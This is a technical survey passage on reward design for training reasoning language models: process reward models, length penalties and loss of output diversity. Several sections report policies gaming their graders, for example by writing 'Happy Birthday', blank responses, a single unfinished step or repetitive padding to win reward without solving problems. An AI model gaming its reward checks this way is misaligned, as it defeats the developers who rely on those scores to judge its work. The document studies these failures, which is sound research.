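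$$p_i^* = \frac{e^{-p_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-p_j/\tau}}\; p_i$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the lowest-scoring step. With PURE's value of 0.1, step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give the middle step 99.8% of the weight. The weighted sum is about 0.20, compared with a plain sum of 2.0.

The table compares the total step reward for five and for ten steps scored 0.9.

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps |
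|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Changes in score, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the logarithms | −0.53 | −1.05 |
| Worst step | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Cheng and colleagues trained their grader on the human labels in PRM800K, then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. They compared each response with the other seven instead of using a critic. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The grader gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and negative scores to mistakes in solving it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

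Training remained stable for much longer with the worst-step rule. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer check | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus the check on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

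Step scores alone did about as well as the answer check, and combining the two did best. But the five-point lead in the middle column is fragile, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a test of only 40 questions.

Even with the worst-step rule, the policy eventually learned to exploit the grader in every run that relied on step scores alone. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe in detail, this happened at training step 270, when the step reward jumped and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Because the PRM scores each step without access to what follows, a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution comes after it. Taking the lowest step score cannot help, because a response with only one harmless step has no bad step.

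A different baseline for the advantage caused another failure by penalising responses with more steps. The policy put everything into one enormous step, so the grader had no separate steps to compare.

Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented these failures in the main runs. But training collapsed again, for a different reason, when the team doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. At training step 361, some very long and repetitive responses reached the right answer, and the verifier accepted them. The grader did not penalize the repetition either, since its training data contained no such text. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving repetitive responses no reward helped little, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

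### Measuring progress with a second model

Preventing padding does not ensure that a step reward teaches the policy anything. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the progress it makes, as measured by a different model's chance of success. They call this model the prover. During training, each step's weight in the update is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_k, a_k) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_k, a_k)$$

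where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, and $A^{\mu}$ is the change that the step makes to the prover's chance. If the prover were the policy itself, the second term would add nothing, because a policy gradient already uses the policy's own advantages.

The prover must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the policy would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% after an alternative step. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps any correct answer would succeed 34% and 76% of the time, so the difference grows from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, it would succeed 97% and almost 100% of the time, and the difference nearly disappears because a strong prover succeeds even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned to keep rephrasing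 the question.

As in potential-based shaping, the changes in the prover's chance of success add up to its final value minus its initial value. But the method credits each step only with its own change, not with the changes that follow. The policy can therefore learn from a useful step in a solution that ends badly, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged no longer holds.

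The team, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the method on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policy reached the outcome-only result in about a sixth of the training iterations. The best prover for both policies was a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. Both policies soon outperformed this prover, but its judgements remained useful.

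### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 but gave them up, and its report lists them among the project's unsuccessful attempts. The team argued that general reasoning has no clearly defined steps and that it is difficult to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale. The team also argued that using a trained PRM leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes additional computation and complicates the process. They accepted that PRMs were good at ranking responses and guiding searches, but found their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

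Reasoning steps are hard to define. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that divided reasoning by sentence, line or explicit tags, and scored the pieces with a language-model judge, rules or measures of uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful signal for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference.

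*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the reasoning into pieces of equal length. For each piece, it measures how much the text so far raises the probability of the rest of a reference solution, which the policy wrote after being shown the correct answer. It uses this measure as a reward only when every correctly formatted response in a group is wrong. Otherwise, it uses the outcome reward.

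PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the shortage of labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines a response's outcome score as a log ratio between two language models:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

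The model $\pi_\phi$ learns only to predict whether whole responses are correct. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response's score splits into a contribution from each token, and these contributions serve as step rewards. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. PRIME retrains $\pi_\phi$ on each new batch of responses and combines the step rewards with the outcome reward, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). This updates $\pi_\phi$ as the policy changes, but the method needs an answer key.

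In two comparisons by other teams, PRIME scored less than one point higher than training with the answer check alone. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 48.9 for PRIME's published model and 48.3 for their own answer-check run. Zhang and colleagues' results on six benchmarks average 44.5 for PRIME and 43.7 for the answer check alone.

Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results on reward hacking for their logarithmic reward. As the reward rose, policies trained with ordinary PRM scores wrote longer, more repetitive responses and became less accurate, while policies trained with the logarithmic reward kept improving. Their model used no answer check during policy training and averaged 48.5 on the six benchmarks, about five points above the answer-check model. Its largest lead, 13 points on AIME 2024, amounts to four of the test's 30 questions. It led by only 1.6 points (77.8%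 to 76.2%) on MATH-500, which has 500 questions.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues at EPFL, May 2026) addresses both the need for step labels and reward hacking. Its grader, uPRM, learns without step labels or an answer key. A language model rates how plausible each possible position of the first error is, and uPRM learns to choose the most plausible ones. The team then used uPRM to supply the rewards in PURE's training procedure, with three runs for each model. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the human labels. The averages below cover three mathematics benchmarks.

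| Policy | Answer check | uPRM | Supervised PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 | Collapsed |

The two mathematics models completed training on uPRM's scores with no sign of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B did learn to exploit uPRM. At about iteration 100, it began writing one correct opening step and then stopping, whereas with the supervised PRM it had begun writing blank or nearly blank responses at about iteration 30. For an equation containing an absolute value, it named the two cases to solve, solved neither, and received a uPRM score of 0.99.

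The researchers then used ordinary supervised learning to train a grader on labels produced by uPRM. The blank responses disappeared, but the policy instead wrote whole solutions as a single step. The weakness that the policy exploits therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on how the grader learns from them.

The results are less encouraging than they appear because, for runs that ended in hacking, the table uses the last model saved before the hacking began. In practice, a developer would need an independent check to know when to stop training. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems also did not reliably prevent hacking, contrary to PURE's findings. With the supervised PRM, the smallest model began hacking sooner when these checks were included.

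### The comparison at equal compute

None of these experiments shows whether step rewards work better when total computation is equal. Training with PURE's step rewards reached the same accuracy as training with the answer check in about 30% as many steps, and Setlur and colleagues report needing a sixth as many training samples, but neither figure includes the grader's computation.

By a rough count, generating a token takes one forward pass through the policy, and training on it takes about as much compute as three. A grader as large as the policy adds one more pass, so each training step takes about a quarter more compute, which PURE's saving would easily offset. But uPRM has 14 billion parameters, so using it with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy more than triples the compute per step. With equal compute, the answer-check run could train for over three times as many iterations, though Gadetsky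 and colleagues gave both runs the same number.

Labelling steps can take far more computation than a training run. PURE's 500 training steps, with 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem, generated 256,000 responses. Labelling *Math-Shepherd*'s 440,000 solutions by sampling would take about 21 million continuations if each solution had six steps. That much computation is worthwhile only if many training runs share the grader, and the grader can become less accurate as a policy improves or changes its style. PURE avoided the computation by using labels that OpenAI had already paid people to write.

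Step rewards are therefore most likely to be worth the extra computation when a suitable grader already exists, the policy is at least as large as the grader, and correct answers are rare. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, and outcome rewards give GRPO no training signal from those groups. Setlur and colleagues found evidence for this on problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. Their policy trained with progress rewards solved many more of these problems than a policy trained on outcomes. When correct answers are common and easy to check, it is probably better to use the same computation to sample more responses.

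DeepSeek's judgement was about much larger training runs. These replies used policies with at most 9 billion parameters, and the PURE and uPRM runs limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's final limit.

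## Rewarding shorter reasoning

Summed step scores encourage a policy to pad its solutions, but reasoning also grows longer when the reward depends only on a correct answer. The extra tokens take computing time in both training and use, so many developers add a length term to the reward.

### Why training lengthens reasoning

An outcome reward does not penalise length, so if another 1,000 tokens of checking make a correct answer even slightly more likely, training favours the checking. Hard problems often do need long solutions, which explains part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses.

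Another part may come from GRPO, which averages the loss within each response first. Each token's weight in the update is therefore the response's advantage divided by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. The table shows the effect on the pen problem.

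| Solution | GRPO advantage | Length | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | 40 | +0.0144 |
| B | +0.58 | 200 | +0.0029 |
| D | −1.73 | 80 | −0.0217 |
| D, padded to 800 tokens | −1.73 | 800 | −0.0022 |

Padding D to ten times its length cuts the penalty on each token by 90%. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore tends to shorten responses when it trains only on correct ones and to lengthen them when it trains only on wrong ones.

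Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, so the bias does not explain all the growth. But under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had almost stopped improving. Responses grew much less under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on test problems were much shorter.

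PPO's objective does not include this division by length, but all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu and colleagues inspected do. One was the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the bias may also have contributed to that model's increasingly long responses.

### Useful and redundant length

In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model writes after it has reached its answer. They found the sentence where the final answer first appears and counted all later reasoning as redundant. In solution B, that would be the last 160 of the 200 tokens. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, a process called distillation. On average, 39.8% of the reasoning was redundant when the answer was correct and 42.5% when it was wrong. On MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of responses.

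These checks can be identified as redundant only after they have confirmed the answer. In the other 4.2% of responses, the answer changed. Chang and colleagues also exclude checks on intermediate steps, which come before the first complete answer and may help make it correct.

The waste is clearer on trivial problems. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, cite a case in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3. Excess length can also reduce accuracy. When Chang and colleagues stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, about 23% of the unfinished ones already contained the correct answer.

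### Target lengths and hard limits

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. In training, each prompt ends with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first model, L1-Exact, learns from the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the response's length, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1 if it has exactly that length and 0.4 if it has 3,000 tokens. A correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of the requested length. The policy also has to fill the requested length when a problem needs less.

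A second model, L1-Max, treats the number as a limit:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

A correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 at the length limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer gets no reward, whatever its length.

On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. Its accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length reward, and most of the loss was on AIME. L1-Max was as accurate as that model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a commercial model with both rewards, using the first for about 300 steps and the second for about 100, with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

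An even simpler rule gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer within a fixed length limit and 0 to everything else. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. Training then amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own short, correct solutions. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average response of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, length fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454 and accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%. A more complex length reward is worth using only if it improves on these results.

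### Comparing answers to the same problem

A fixed target ignores how much reasoning a problem needs. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength $\alpha$ is at least 0 and less than 1. Kimi k1.5, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also had a length penalty that compared responses within a group, according to Chang and colleagues.

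For the pen problem, the correct answers are 40, 200 and 60 tokens long, so $\mu$ is 100 and $s$ is about 71. The table shows the rewards at a strength of 0.5.

| Solution | Length | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | σ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −0.84 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| B | 200 | +1.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 60 | −0.56 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| D | 80 | – | – | 0 |

Every correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but the flawed C gets a higher reward than the careful B. To compute each response's advantage, Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other responses from its own, which gives C 0.34 and B only 0.04. If the strength of the length penalty were above about 0.57, B's advantage would be negative, and training would make a correct, sound solution less likely. DRPO avoids this by weighing lengths only among correct responses, so the learning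 signal for a correct response is always positive (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*).

Arora and Zanette prove that their reward leaves accuracy intact, but only for an idealised policy that can learn to answer every training problem correctly. In practice, accuracy fell slightly when they trained distilled models for 100 steps on 3,200 problems. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. At 0.2, its responses to AIME problems fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. The penalty did not cause all of the reduction in length, because responses also became shorter at a strength of zero.

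The results depended on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group whose answers are all correct, the rewards differ only in the length term, and the division scales these differences to the same size however small they are. Without D, the division would give solutions A, B and C advantages of +0.84, −1.41 and +0.56 whether the strength of the length term was 0.5 or 0.005. When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

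### Charging more for easy problems

Xiang and colleagues make the price of a token depend on how often the policy solves the problem. Their adaptive length penalty (ALP) uses the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, n \max\!\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the $G$ responses in the group that are correct. On the pen problem, $p$ is 0.75, so B's 160 extra tokens cost $120\beta$. On a problem that the policy solves once in 16 attempts, they would cost $10\beta$. GRPO already samples a group of responses for each problem, so estimating the difficulty takes no extra computation.

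After 100 steps of training with ALP, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a distilled model that had already been trained further with reinforcement learning, used about half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before. Arora and Zanette's model, whose reward contains no measure of difficulty, used 4.57 times as many. The two models had different training data and starting points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ALP's scaling.

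Xiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^{-7}$, so even a 16,384-token answer to a problem that the policy always solves loses less than 0.002 in reward. Such a small penalty probably has most of its effect in groups whose answers are all correct, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the penalties contain the same factor of $1/G$, which the division cancels. Training therefore favours shorter answers as strongly on the hardest problems as on the easiest ones.

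### Penalising only redundant text

ALP and the other designs above count every token equally. Chang and colleagues penalise only what follows the first appearance of the final answer:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 - \beta L_{\text{tail}})$$

$L_{\text{tail}}$ is the length of the later text, and $\beta$ is 0.0002 for the smaller model and 0.0005 for the larger. At the lower value, B's 160 tokens of repeated checks reduce its reward by 0.03, while A and C receive no penalty. The reward does not directly encourage the policy to shorten the work that leads to the answer. *TRiMS* (2026) describes LC-R1, which combines a penalty on total length with a reward for removing ineffective segments.

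APR reportedly shortened responses by 53% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and made both more accurate. But the tests limited every response to 8,192 tokens, which put the original models at a disadvantage because they write longer responses. On AIME 2024, the smaller APR model scored 29.0% and its original scored 19.2%. In *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same original averaged 11,815 tokens and scored 28.7%, almost the same as the APR model. The larger APR model scored 44.0%, and its original scored 37.7% under the limit. Zhao and colleagues measured that original at 54.0% when it could write longer responses. The test conditions differed in other ways, but APR may well have reduced the larger model's accuracy on hard problems.

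None of these length rewards can detect C's false steps. Li and colleagues combine the answer check with scores from a process reward model. They take a weighted average of the step scores, with more weight on early and high-scoring steps, and divide it by $\ln(K + e)$, where $K$ is the number of steps. If every step scores 0.9, A scores 0.44 with five steps and B scores 0.35 with ten. The weighting can hide errors. If the grader gives C's three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, C scores 0.49, more than A. The method still raised a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 28.7% to 36.7%, a gain of two or three questions, while cutting its average response from 11,815 tokens to 2,779.

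### When training collapses

L1-Exact and ALP also apply their length terms to wrong answers. Short-RL penalises only correct answers, or switches the penalty off when accuracy drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how much this choice matters. In their June study, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per problem. Apart from a small reward for layout, the main comparison used

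$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{n}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{n}{L}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. A correct answer earns a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the length term for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

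| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, but so did one of the two runs without it. If half of all runs collapsed regardless of $\beta$, all three runs with the term would still collapse one time in eight. Lee and colleagues also cite methods with other reward formulas, reporting that all eight with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that had no such term or used a simple threshold. They appear to count GRPO-LEAD among the eight, although the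 formula they list for it gives every wrong answer −1, regardless of length.

They attribute the collapse to a steady pressure to shorten wrong answers. This pressure becomes very large when a group's answers are all wrong and similar in length, because GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero. The explanation assumes a penalty that grows with length, but their formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. With $\beta = 0.01$, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.0088 and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.0002. A run with the reward $c - 0.3n/L$, which does penalize length, also collapsed, so the collapse may not depend on whether the reward favors shorter or longer wrong answers.

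In a group of 16, dividing by the standard deviation can never produce an advantage larger than $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. But it can turn trivial differences in length into advantages of ordinary size, as Arora and Zanette showed for groups of correct answers. All five runs in the table rewarded brevity in correct answers, so the division could have contributed to every collapse, including the one at $\beta = 0$. Lee and colleagues kept the division in all their runs and so could not test this possibility, which leaves the mechanism behind the collapses unsettled.

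ALP has not collapsed in its other tests, although it also penalises the length of wrong answers. Xiang and colleagues trained with it for only 100 steps. Nohara and colleagues trained for up to 480 steps with a configuration based on DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. In those groups, rewards differ only because of length. Chang and colleagues chose DAPO for a similar reason.

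The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose, the adaptive correct-only efficiency reward (ACOER), gives wrong answers no length term. A correct answer earns

$$r = 1 + \alpha_t\, \frac{\log\left(1 + 5(1 - n/B_t)\right)}{\log 6}$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. An answer at the budget scores 1, and a shorter one scores more. The strength $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds up, and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the last 100 steps. Answers that reach 1.2 times the budget need a separate rule, because the logarithm is undefined from that length on.

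After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. GRPO with no length reward kept accuracy at 88.8% and cut tokens by 26%. On the hardest level of MATH-500, ACOER's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of about five problems. On MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1%. The ACOER results come from a single training run, and one of the two runs at $\beta = 0$ also avoided collapse, so they are weak evidence that ACOER prevents collapse.

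### The best length, and the cost of shortening

To find out how long reasoning should be, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models with up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the method and strength of length control but kept the rest of the training the same for each model. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in mathematics and programming. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

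The most common answer among many samples kept getting more accurate as reasoning grew longer, even at lengths where the accuracy of individual samples had stopped rising or begun to fall. Suppose a policy trained to reason briefly solves one problem in nine samples out of ten and a second problem in only one, usually giving the same wrong answer to the second. Its average accuracy is 50%, and its most common answer is correct only on the first problem. A policy that reasons at length might solve the first problem in five samples out of ten and the second in four, with its wrong answers scattered. Its average accuracy is only 45%, but its most common answer is correct on both problems. A developer who plans to use the most common of many answers should therefore allow longer reasoning than one who will use a single answer.

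Average results can also hide losses on hard problems. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter L1 model scored 0.8 points below its original model on GSM8K (91.7% against 92.5%) but 14.7 points below it on AIME 2024 (39.3% against 54.0%), a difference of more than four of the 30 questions. Its average AIME response shrank from 13,960 tokens to 3,390. Shortening responses to roughly this length need not cause such a large loss, since the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on its own short solutions scored 52.6% with 4,594 tokens.

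Most of these experiments trained and tested models only on mathematics, so there is much less evidence about unfamiliar subjects. Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1 on science questions, law-school admission questions and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, none of which were in its length training. On the science and law questions, L1 matched the comparison model at similar lengths, but that model had been trained with a 4,000-token limit. L1 missed the requested length by 20–40%, a larger error than in mathematics. A policy that has learned to stop at its first answer loses little accuracy on MATH-500, where later checks rarely change the answer, but it may lose more in a subject where its first answer is often wrong.

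## Rewarding variety, and combining several rewards

Rewarding brevity can make a policy's solutions more alike, and so can rewarding only correct answers. A correct answer of £8 gets the same reward whether the policy can reach it in one way or five. Some developers therefore also reward variety, which means they have several rewards to combine.

Solutions can differ in wording, method or final answer. "12 pens make 4 groups of three" and "four lots of three pens" differ only in wording. Counting groups and finding the price of one pen are different methods, and £8 and £24 are different answers. For reasoning, variety of method is usually the most useful, because a second method can succeed where the first fails. Variety of wording is easy to measure but of little use. When a problem has only one correct answer, trying different answers helps mainly if the policy's most likely answer is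 wrong.

### Why training narrows the policy

The usual measure of variety is entropy, which describes how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. It is 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Average entropy typically falls during training. It is a crude measure of variety, because a choice between two synonyms counts as much as a choice between two methods.

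Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a self-reinforcing cycle. Training most often reinforces the correct solutions that the policy already samples most often, so they become even more common.

For example, suppose a simplified policy counts groups in 60% of its solutions, uses the price of one pen in 10%, and gets the other 30% wrong. Each kind of solution has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy gradient changes each score by the solution's probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.7, with the subtraction done first.

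| Kind of solution | Probability | Reward | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts groups | 0.60 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.675 |
| Uses the price of one pen | 0.10 | 1 | +0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

The second method earned full reward and still became slightly less likely, because the first method's score rose so much more.

### When pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls

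To see what this narrowing costs, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers sample $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

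$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct response among four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Suppose a benchmark contains two problems, and training makes the policy much better at the first but almost eliminates its rare successes on the second.

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 28% | 98% |
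| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Chen and colleagues measured a milder version of this. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@64 fell from 94.0% to 91.0%. The loss matters most when a program, such as a test suite or proof checker, can pick out the one correct attempt.

Rare correct solutions are easily lost because they seldom appear in training. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and can eliminate the rare solution before training reinforces it.

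Evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty prevents this. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that without the penalty, a 104-billion-parameter model's entropy collapsed and its reward crashed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

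### New abilities or sharper old ones

Yue and colleagues mainly asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 test problems during GRPO training.

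| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues checked two problems and found that the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more probable responses. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap at large $k$, so lower entropy was only part of the cause. The team concluded that training had sharpened existing abilities. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every $k$.

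One reply is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if a language-model judge also approved the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, and no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the base model's successes, though. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved, and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for five of its six problems and the trained model for four of its six.

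Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound response is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the responses are sound, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, this is +0.61, and the average for unsound responses is −0.61. Solution C still gets a positive advantage, but most responses like it do not. The argument fails on problems where a particular mistake regularly leads to the right answer.

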